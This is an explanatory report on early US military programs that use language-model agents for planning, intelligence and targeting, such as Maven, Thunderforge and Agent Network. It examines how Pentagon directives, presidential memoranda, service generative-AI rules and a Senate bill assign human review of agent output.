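# Language-model agents in US military planning and intelligence: the early programs and where they place human review

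## Background: language-model agents and military staff work

Since 2023 the US military has brought large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, into its office work, campaign planning, intelligence reporting and targeting. The early tools were mostly chatbots. By the middle of 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had launched a network of software agents to scan intelligence systems and present options to commanders. These programs are decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends human decisions but does not itself apply force. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, deals with machines that apply force themselves.

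### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, computer code or tool commands in reply to a prompt. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in an August 2023 memo that such systems generate content with "a level of detail and apparent coherence" that used to require a human author, Inside Defense reported. An LLM composes a likely continuation of the text it receives, and its false statements, which engineers call hallucinations, can be as fluent as its true ones.

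An LLM on its own has only the information it learned in training, so it lacks last night's convoy reports. Retrieval software can supply them by searching a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adding those passages to the prompt. The model can then base its answer on current material, provided the search found the right passages. In tool use, the model writes a command, such as a database query or a calculation, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model as text.

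An agent is software in which an LLM carries out a task in several steps, calling tools or data sources, with little or no prompting between steps. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a report for a Pentagon information center, Friar and Payne (2025) describe agents that analyze data, make decisions and act "with minimal human intervention".

Suppose a logistics officer types one sentence telling an agent to compare three routes for a fuel convoy. The agent searches the headquarters' files and retrieves road surveys, bridge inspections and a threat summary. It passes distances and speeds to a calculator, which returns 4.5 hours for route A (180 km at 40 km/h), 4 hours for route B (240 km at 60 km/h) and 5 hours for route C (150 km at 30 km/h). Then it gives the officer a single table of times, bridge limits and threats, with route B at the top.

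Suppose that the inspection of route B's bridge dates from before a flood, and that a newer one sits in a folder the search missed. The recommendation is then wrong even though the arithmetic is right. An officer who sees only the table cannot find the mistake, but one who also sees the list of retrieved files and their dates might, given a few minutes. With a chatbot, the officer would have read each answer before typing the next question, whereas an agent does not pause between steps unless its designers build in pauses.

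### How a headquarters plans

A commander works through a staff of officers responsible for intelligence, operations, logistics, law and other areas. The Army calls its planning routine the military decision-making process, and joint headquarters (those that command several services at once) follow a similar one. When a mission arrives from above, the staff first works out what it requires and what limits apply, then briefs the commander, who corrects that analysis and gives guidance. The staff then drafts several courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans that set out which units go where, in what order and with what support. Officers wargame each COA by playing out the enemy's likely replies move by move. The staff then compares the COAs against agreed criteria and recommends one. The commander chooses a COA or sends them back, and the staff writes up the chosen one as an order.

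People check one another's work at several points in this process. The commander does so twice, after the first analysis and when choosing a course of action. The wargame is also a check, though nobody calls it one, because the logistics officer can point out, for example, that the operations officer's plan runs out of fuel on the third day. Subordinate headquarters also check the order when they try to plan their own part of it.

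The early checks probably matter most. In a handbook on the process, the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that when a staff does not know the steps well, early errors cause more trouble as planning goes on. If the staff misreads the mission, every COA will contain the same error, so comparing the COAs will not expose it.

### How intelligence becomes a report

Intelligence work follows its own sequence of steps. Collectors gather raw material such as intercepted calls, satellite images and informants' accounts. Specialists translate, label and file it. Analysts then assess it and write a report for the commander or official who needs it.

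The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for the writing stage in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that binds every US intelligence agency. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain they are and why, and consider other explanations. They must also distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. The directive defines terms for probability, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent.

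These rules let a second person trace how the analyst got from the sources to the conclusion. In practice a supervisor or editor usually does some of this before a report goes out, though the directive leaves the arrangement to the head of each agency. The directive does require each agency to run a regular program that evaluates its products against the standards. This improves later reports but does little for a commander who has already acted on a bad one.

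### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle consists of finding a possible target, checking and approving it, striking it, and assessing the result. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out the six phases that all the U.S. services share.

| Phase | Work | Who checks, and what |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and intent | The commander sets the goals that every target must serve | Nobody yet; this phase sets the terms for later checks |
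| 2. Target development | Staff study the enemy's systems, nominate targets and rank them | Intelligence agencies vet the underlying intelligence; the staff validate that the target still matters and that a strike would comply with the law of war |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons or other means to the effect they want and estimate the odds of success | The estimates go forward to inform the commander |
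| 4. Decision and force assignment | Staff turn approved targets into tasking orders | The commander approves the ranked list, whole or in part |
| 5. Planning and execution | Units plan the mission and carry it out | Unit planners and intelligence specialists check the target information, which may include the coordinates |
| 6. Assessment | Staff measure what the strike achieved | Analysts compare the result with the intended effect, and the cycle starts again |

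Vetting means checking whether the intelligence about a target is sound, while validation means checking whether the target is still worth striking and lawful to strike. Validation continues until the strike happens or the target is removed from the list.

The time this takes depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting allows time to put the target into a plan. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for that, some of which call for an immediate response, so the same questions have to be answered in much less time. Higher authorities must be notified of targets that exceed national thresholds, for instance because of the expected harm to civilians.

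In phase 5, the Air Force wants planners to verify aim-point coordinates, elevations and fuze settings when direct electronic transfer of the data "is not possible or fails". That check looks for copying errors. Under the doctrine, planners already rely on automation to copy the numbers accurately when the transfer works, but a coordinate that was wrong before the transfer will still be wrong after it.

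### Networks and Impact Levels

The models an officer can use depend on which network holds the officer's data. The US government sorts classified information into confidential, secret and top secret, according to DW, and the military runs separate networks to keep the levels apart. Routine email and office files travel on an unclassified network, NIPRNet. Much operational planning happens on a secret-level network, SIPRNet, and the most sensitive intelligence stays on top-secret systems. A model on one network cannot search files on another unless someone first transfers them.

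LLMs mostly run in large commercial data centers, so the Pentagon also has to decide which data may go into which cloud. It does this with Impact Levels, which combine the type of information with the damage that a leak, a corruption of the data or an outage would do. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the agency that runs the military's networks, defines four of them:

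- Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control.
- Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which the government may not simply publish.
- Level 5 is for controlled information that needs more protection, and includes unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 is for classified information up to secret, and only in government clouds that stand alone or connect to secret networks.

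The guide defines no higher level, and other policies cover missions classified above secret. But officials also refer to an Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

In practice this has meant many models for office work and very few for operations. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, began on unclassified networks. The Maven Smart System, the map and workflow software that US commands use for intelligence, targeting and command, runs on classified networks. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Anthropic's models had powered all of Maven's LLM features up to the spring of 2026. An Impact Level grades only the protection of data, so a model approved for Level 6 may still give wrong answers about the secret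 documents it can now search.

### Offices and firms

- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), under Cameron Stanley, runs the Pentagon's main AI programs.
- The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys prototypes from commercial technology firms.
- Combatant commands are the headquarters that run US operations in a region or function, such as Central Command (CENTCOM) in the Middle East, or Pacific Command, which went by INDOPACOM until 2026.
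- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyzes imagery and has produced image-recognition models for Maven.
- Palantir, a data-integration company, builds the Maven Smart System.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks.
- OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply AI for those networks too.
- Lumbra, a newer firm, supplies software that coordinates agents.

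### From Task Force Lima to Agent Network

The Pentagon's first organized look at LLMs was Task Force Lima, which CDAO (2023) announced on August 10, 2023. Hicks told it to evaluate generative AI across the department and recommend how to use it. DefenseScoop reported that interim guidance on risks and good practice was due within 45 days. The group was also to speed up promising projects, connect scattered ones and educate users.

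Its findings came out sixteen months later in CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). The task force saw wide opportunities in operations and administration. It also listed hallucinations, answers that nobody can explain, security weaknesses and "limited test and evaluation techniques" as constraints on deployment. It concluded that leaders should use the technology only where it is well suited, and that users should understand its limits before relying on it where safety or security is at stake. The summary recommended more pilots with embedded test teams and the closure of the task force.

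The successor was the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which CDAO set up with DIU. According to the 315th Airlift Wing's news page, its scope covered 15 uses, from command and control to software development, with pilots in four of them, including two in warfighting. The Pentagon was therefore moving LLMs toward command decisions while its own review still listed test methods as a weak point. The review itself wanted pilots, partly in order to learn from them. But human checks on the output mattered more because testing could not yet provide much assurance.

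The main events since 2023 are these:

- August 2023: Hicks sets up Task Force Lima.
- May 2024: CDAO awards Palantir almost half a billion dollars to expand the Maven Smart System tenfold, according to Breaking Defense (2024).
- November 2024: Palantir and Anthropic announce a partnership to bring Claude to classified networks.
- December 2024: Task Force Lima closes and the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell takes over.
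- March 2025: DIU announces Thunderforge, a project to apply AI agents to theater-level planning.
- July 2025: The Pentagon renews and expands its work with Anthropic under a new contract.
- December 2025: GenAI.mil opens.
- January 12, 2026: The Pentagon releases its AI Acceleration Strategy, which CDAO pursues through seven "pace-setting projects".
- Early 2026: Talks over the Anthropic contract break down over limits on military use, and the Pentagon labels the company a supply chain risk.
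- February 2026: The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, begins, with Maven in use for targeting.
- March 2026: Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg orders that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable funding, in a memo that Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes.
- May 1, 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight firms, Anthropic not among them, to deploy AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks.
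- June 25, 2026: The Pentagon unveils Agent Network, the second pace-setting project, on the date that MeriTalk gives.

Speed is the main selling point of these programs. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026) credited Maven and a companion data platform with shortening targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The Department of War promises commanders options "within seconds" in its launch notice for Agent Network, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, and says they remain in charge of every decision.

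Both promises could be kept. But a commander's approval comes late in each of these chains, and it has always depended on earlier work by people the commander may never meet, such as the analyst who vetted the intelligence or the logistics officer who objected in the wargame. If agents now do much of the intermediate work, some of those earlier checks may stay, some may move, and some may disappear without anyone deciding to drop them. For each program, the question is who checks what, and with how much time and information.

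## What the written rules require of human judgment

Five public documents set out what the US government expects of people who use military AI: the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles of 2020, Directive 3000.09, an international Political Declaration of 2023, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 known as NSPM-11. None specifies who must check a plan or a target list that an agent has drafted. Directive 3000.09 has the most detailed requirements, but it covers only weapon systems. The other four cover planning and intelligence software, but they require less, or require something other than human judgment.

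### The AI Ethical Principles

The secretary of defense adopted the principles in a memo of February 21, 2020. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is the formal title of Directive 3000.09, reprints all five:

- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
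- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data sources.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: the Pentagon can detect unintended consequences and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

The principles bind Pentagon personnel and cover AI capabilities in general, so they apply to planning agents and tools that summarize intelligence as well as to drones. But they do not specify any step at which someone must check the work. An officer who skims an agent's draft for two minutes and one who traces every source could both claim to have exercised appropriate judgment and care.

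The principles on reliability and traceability have more practical effect. The reliability principle calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", but a general-purpose LLM answers questions on any subject, and testers cannot cover uses that nobody has listed. A staff can cite the traceability principle to insist on seeing an agent's sources. In the fuel-convoy example, the logistics officer could ask for the list of retrieved files along with the finished table.

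### Directive 3000.09

The directive binds every part of the Pentagon, including the services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. That is reasonable for a rule that covers both a ship's missile defenses and a loitering drone. It also means the wording alone would rarely be enough to show that someone had broken the rule.

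The rule on human judgment gets most of its practical force from the requirements around it. Weapon systems must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status and how to switch functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Lawyers must review a weapon before the Pentagon buys or modifies it.

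The directive also requires additional approvals for autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including certain defensive systems that an operator supervises.

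Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior approvals, though the rules on testing and interfaces still apply. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under this definition, its software may identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones and determine when to fire, so long as the operator keeps control over target selection.

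### Where the directive stops

The directive regulates machines that find and rank targets only when they are part of a weapon system. The last of its seven exclusions is "Autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems".

If software aboard an armed drone ranks three trucks for the drone's operator, the directive applies, and the software needs realistic testing, an understandable interface and data sources that people can audit. Now suppose an agent in a headquarters ranks the same trucks from intelligence reports, an officer approves the top one, and the staff sends its coordinates to an aircraft's crew. A mistake in the ranking could kill the same people, but the agent is not part of the aircraft, so the exclusion probably puts it outside the directive.

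The directive probably does not cover planning agents, but its wording leaves some doubt. It uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms without adding to it, so a lawyer could argue that software with a direct link to a weapon's controls is part of the weapon. That argument weakens as the link becomes less direct, and it is very weak for an agent that drafts courses of action.

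The directive still applies to the guided bomb that the aircraft drops. The bomb counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selected its target, but the directive does not specify how the operator must make that selection. An officer who accepted the first target on a machine's list seems to meet this condition, just as one who studied the imagery for an hour does.

Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the directive requires senior officials to verify that its design allows for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes for the weapon". This is the one part of their review that could lead them to examine the planning software. The officials don't review ordinary guided weapons, so the requirement doesn't affect strikes that use them.

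The gap matters because much of the harm AI could do in war does not depend on autonomous weapons. A second Just Security article, on the military AI bills before Congress, notes that autonomous weapons are only one category of military AI that may affect civilians.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and several dozen other countries have since endorsed it. Its definition of military AI covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so on paper it closes much of the gap. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They also agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, whether or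 not a weapon is involved.

That is closer to a rule for the officer who reads an agent's draft than anything in Directive 3000.09. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it lets each government decide what counts as enough training or oversight. Its current standing in Washington is unclear, since neither the January 2026 strategy nor NSPM-11 mentions it.

### The January 2026 strategy

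The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth dated January 9, addressed to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and the heads of defense agencies. It applies directly to planning software. One of the projects that it orders is Agent Network, whose scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the targeting cycle up to and including the strike.)

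Most of the memo's requirements concern speed. CDAO must make the newest commercial models available to users within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that do not come from statute. The memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

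One passage of the memo redefines "Responsible AI" to require that models answer objectively, without ideological "tuning", and come without vendor policies that limit lawful military use. The memo does not mention human judgment, the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09, but it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the memo's "any lawful use" order as a sign that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

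It is unclear whether the 2020 principles survive the memo. The memo does not repeal them, and the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 still incorporates them. An official could comply with both the memo and most of the principles, since the memo does not forbid auditing a model or switching one off. The reliability principle is harder to reconcile with the memo, because testing a model across well-defined uses takes time and the memo's 30 days must also cover delivery and integration. The principles probably remain formally in effect but no longer have senior backing.

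Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than statute, so on a literal reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it. Under the directive's own waiver procedure, the deputy secretary can waive only the senior approvals. The memo does not explain how the board's authority fits with that procedure.

### NSPM-11

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems, so it applies to both planning agents and intelligence tools. It rescinds National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject, and the guidance issued under it. Nobody outside the government can enforce NSPM-11 in court.

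The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the document. "Human oversight" appears once, in the opening section, as something that America's competitors neglect. The sections that contain orders use other terms, which require different things of a person.

| Term | Where it appears | Meaning in the text | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Directive 3000.09 | No definition; concerns the use of force | Exercise some judgment over the use of force, of an unstated amount |
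| Controllability | NSPM-11 | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed" | Watch and correct, possibly after the staff has used the output |
| Chain of command | NSPM-11 | The designated succession of people who hold authority | Hold the authority; the text names no particular check |
| Accountability | NSPM-11 | No definition; falls on commanders, directors and agency heads | Answer for whether the organization met its obligations |

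The accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that their organizations meet "these obligations". The obligations, set out in the same paragraph, concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. Commanders are already accountable for their strikes under military law, but this clause does not require them to examine what an agent recommends.

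Suppose an agent ranks 40 targets and a commander approves the whole list in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds per target. The agent is controllable because officers can monitor it and shut it down, and the chain of command is intact because the right person gave the order. The commander could satisfy both terms without looking at the intelligence behind any of the targets. If the standard requiring an appropriate level of human judgment applied, one could at least argue that 15 seconds per target does not meet it.

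NSPM-11 defines controllability, and engineers can build and test monitoring and shutdown functions. Directive 3000.09 does not define human judgment. The memorandum does not repeal the directive's human-judgment standard, but it orders the Pentagon to update the directive so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and follow the memorandum's own policy section. An update could meet those terms with or without the existing language on human judgment.

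A less noticed order in the memorandum may matter more for planning agents. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. That policy's scope does not depend on whether a system is a weapon, so it could set rules for the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Another order called for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days. A classified annex was also due, so some of the rules may never be public.

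### The revision of Directive 3000.09

The 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on September 3, 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it. Congress should know which happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons. The law does not require the secretary to notify the public.

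The order drew attention to a document that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* called "relatively obscure." A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment.

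There is a decent case for the 2023 revision changing little. Michael Horowitz, who led it as the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported. He also said one aim was a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). The text has room to adapt because it sorts weapons by what they can do without an operator, so the categories do not depend on any particular technology, and because it requires the under secretary for policy to keep reviewing the guidance as technology advances. Officials also expected to return to the directive, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that they recognized the importance of updating policy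 as AI matured.

That flexibility helps the rules cover new kinds of weapon, but an agent that is not a weapon is excluded however broadly one reads the categories.

Just Security recommends narrower changes to the definitions. One is to the definition of "specific target group", the discrete set of targets that an operator may assign to a semi-autonomous weapon. If a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks and who would be responsible if they hit an unlawful target. The directive's glossary already rules out general classes of target, such as a model of tank, so the uncertainty is mostly about groups that change after the operator has selected them. An agent's target list can become outdated in the same way.

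The Just Security article's other recommendation is to decide where agentic planning fits in the Pentagon's definitions, because it finds no clear place for such software there. It cites the company Scale AI, which describes agents that "plan, test, and execute" multi-step actions and offer commanders courses of action. The article also raises the possibility that autonomy will come to lie in a network of connected systems rather than in any one weapon, which would make it harder to apply a policy that looks at weapons one at a time.

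CSIS has proposed a bigger change, treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. The directive's present rules would then require realistic testing, legal review, operator training and auditable data for the software that finds and ranks targets. These would be substantial gains, but it is hard to decide where the chain begins. A tool that translates intercepted calls contributes to targeting, and so in a sense does a forecast of fuel supplies. If the definition included all such tools, the testing rules would apply to hundreds of ordinary programs, many of which change every few weeks.

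The proposal would also have a limited effect on human review. As long as an officer approves each target, the whole chain would count as semi-autonomous and would not need senior approval. The interface would have to be understandable, but the officer could still approve a target in 15 seconds. It is worth deciding whether the directive covers an agent, but a revision would also need to state what the reviewer must see and have time to check, which neither proposal's changes to the definitions would settle.

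### The Senate's defense bill

Congress has come closer to specifying this. According to Liang, the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up on June 10, would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Most of the language follows a bill from Democratic Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly also contributed a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

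The bill goes on to list what the systems it covers must have:

- supervision by human operators, with monitoring data good enough to support it;
- a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe that returns it to manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The record-keeping rule would be the most useful for human review because reviewers could check why a machine chose a target and investigators could reconstruct a bad strike. The bill would also write the directive's senior approval process into law, set up a repository for failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office for testing, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

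The same bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and Liang finds it largely supportive of generative AI and agents. It is less clear how far the human-judgment clauses would apply to planning software. Their wording centers on the use of force, so they more plausibly cover an agent that ranks targets than one that drafts a campaign plan.

On June 5, the House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version that defers more to the Pentagon, telling it to update its policy itself. In an earlier subcommittee text, the committee titled the relevant section "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems", which, read literally, covers more than weapons.

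The clauses were not yet law at last report. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills on October 15 in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still the committee text. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits. The contents of the final bill remained open on November 12, when Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

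Passage would write the standard for human judgment into law, though the Pentagon's practice might stay the same. A directive now sets the standard, and the Pentagon can rewrite it as long as it tells the defense committees. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it could not waive a standard that Congress had enacted.

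## Service rules for generative AI users, 2023 to 2025

Directive 3000.09 did not cover office and planning software, but the services wrote their own instructions for people who use generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images or code. Between September 2023 and July 2025, nearly all of them required the person who typed the prompt to check the answer. None of the general rules is known to require a second reader or to set aside time for checking. Any logs they require show what the model produced but not whether anyone checked it.

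### Six sets of rules

The Navy was the first service to issue rules. Jane Rathbun, its acting chief information officer, told users in a September 2023 memo to proofread and fact-check both their inputs and the outputs, Federal News Network reported. They also had to test AI-written code away from live systems before using it.

Later that month, on September 29, the Space Force stopped most use of generative AI. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, a memo from Lisa Costa, its chief technology and innovation officer, forbade personnel to put government data into generative AI without official approval. Federal News Network reported that a Space Force memo went further and prohibited generative AI for any work publication, even if the input was already public.

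Task Force Lima's interim guidance for the whole Pentagon followed in October and allowed the services to set their own stricter rules. The guidance was for internal use, but a spokesperson summarized it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*.

The U.S. Army's main text is *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (June 2024), a memo from Leonel Garciga, the service's chief information officer. The U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024) repeats much of it almost word for word. The Air Force keeps its AI strategy behind a military login. Its fullest public account of what users must do seems to be the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), which covers the service's own chatbot.

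The first three rows of this table rest on press accounts, so "none reported" is weaker than "none".

| Rule | Who checks an output | Record of the check | Barred or restricted | Disclosure of AI use | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, September 2023 | The user | None reported | Sensitive or classified data in unregulated tools; commercial models "not recommended" for operations before security approval | None reported | Leaders of the organization are accountable |
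| Space Force, September 2023 | None reported | None reported | Government data in any generative AI without approval; work publications | None reported | None reported |
| Pentagon interim guidance, October 2023 | The user | None reported | In public tools, anything not cleared for public release | Encouraged | Users are accountable for outcomes |
| Army, June 2024 | The user | None | Government data for training or connecting tools on commercial networks, without the chief information officer's approval | Users "should" label documents | "Existing policy" |
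| Marine Corps, December 2024 | The user | None | Systems on commercial networks without an authority to operate | Users are responsible for labeling | "Existing policy" |
| Air Force chatbot FAQ, July 2025 | The user | None, though the system logs interactions | Classified, export-controlled, personal and health data | None stated | None stated |

### The user as reviewer

The Army and the Marine Corps both tell users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". Under the Army memo, users are responsible for accepting a tool's output and for any product or decision they make with its help, though they are not inherently responsible for the output itself. Both services also require system owners to ensure that users can tell which systems rely on generative AI and can reject what it produces.

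This rule is sensible for most office work. The user knows the question and often has the source documents at hand, and a second reader for every job description would probably cost more than the mistakes. But the rule is weakest when the user is least familiar with the subject. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), an infantry corporal described writing whole standard operating procedures with the Pentagon's new platform, which had covered points the corporal hadn't thought of. The corporal also stressed the need to fact-check. Those new points were the useful part of the draft, but the corporal was least equipped to check them.

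The other difficulty is the time needed to check the output. Suppose an Army captain uses a chatbot to draft a readiness report containing 40 factual statements, and each takes three minutes to check, or two hours in total. If the report is due in 30 minutes, the captain can verify only ten. The Army's rule makes the captain responsible for the other 30 as well, but does not allow extra time to check them.

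A few passages suggest review by more than one person. The Army memo calls for a "robust review process", but it says only that the process "may include" human expertise, and the list of duties has no step for it. The Navy memo, as Federal News Network describes it, comes closer to an exception because it makes an organization's leaders accountable for violations and unintended consequences that users cause, which gives leaders a reason to ask for a second reader. Army and Marine commands may also add one under the governance processes that both services tell them to develop, so practice in a careful unit could be stricter than the text.

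All of this guidance fits a chatbot better than an agent. On a literal reading, verifying "all outputs prior to use" would require the officer in the fuel-convoy example to approve every search and calculation, leaving the agent no more autonomous than a chatbot.

### What the logs and labels record

The Army added the strongest record-keeping rule in August 2025. In the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), Garciga ordered system and application owners to capture prompts, outputs and the exchanges between them. The memo is somewhat inconsistent about what counts as a record. One paragraph orders owners to retain all user interactions as official records, while another asks them to determine which parts qualify. Prompts and outputs that count as government records are open to requests under the Freedom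 of Information Act.

An investigator could use such a log to compare the model's draft with the document that went out. A word-for-word match would suggest that the user reviewed the draft only lightly, although a careful reviewer might also have found nothing to change. The log would not show whether the user had opened any sources.

The Air Force chatbot's FAQ describes its logs as a security measure and warns users that the government may monitor what they type. As it prepared to close the chatbot, the Air Force warned users in a memo that chat histories would no longer be available and that they should save critical content elsewhere, DefenseScoop reported. It is unclear whether the Air Force kept the audit logs.

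Labels also help readers, who know to check a document more closely when they see that an LLM wrote part of it. The Marine Corps makes users responsible for labeling and the Army recommends it, but neither asks users to state on the label what they verified.

Guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) mostly concerned projects. Its "Guidelines and Guardrails" memo of July 2024 is available only to authorized personnel who request it in writing. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a public companion that December, which offers assessments for leaders of generative AI projects. These assessments can improve a tool before anyone uses it, but an officer who uses the tool still has to judge each output alone.

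### What happens to a user who does not check

The Army and Marine Corps texts both leave misuse of government software to "existing policy" and cite two references for it. The Army's references are a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, neither of which sets penalties. The Marine Corps kept the Army's reference letters but attached a different list, so the letters in its clause refer to a 2022 strategy document and the Navy's 2023 memo, which the list marks as superseded.

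Any real penalty would have to come from general military law. Tully Legal's *Generative AI at the DoW*, a law firm's warning to service members, argues that whoever signs a document is liable for false information in it, whatever tool produced the text. It adds that putting secret material into an unclassified tool could lead to an investigation and punishment. The firm has a commercial interest in giving such warnings, but the point about secret material is fairly safe because the prohibition is clear. A failure to check is harder to punish because the rule uses the word "should", and without a record of the check a command would probably struggle to prove that nobody made one.

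### A stricter rule for press releases

The Pentagon wrote a more demanding rule only for public affairs work, such as news releases, official photographs and dealings with the media. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on July 28, 2025, and binds every part of the Pentagon, including the combatant commands.

Before an office uses generative AI to produce anything for the public, it must have a written-out answer to most of the questions that the service memos leave open:

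- The office needs an oversight plan that addresses who will review and verify the outputs.
- The plan may set criteria for the reviewer, such as correct attribution, authoritative sources and whether newer information has overtaken a statement.
- Someone must have tested the tool for public affairs work, and the office must keep monitoring it.
- A public notice is mandatory when AI created content central to the product, and recommended when it only edited the text.
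- The file's metadata must record both the use of AI and the review.
- If nobody can verify an output as fit for release, the office may not release it.

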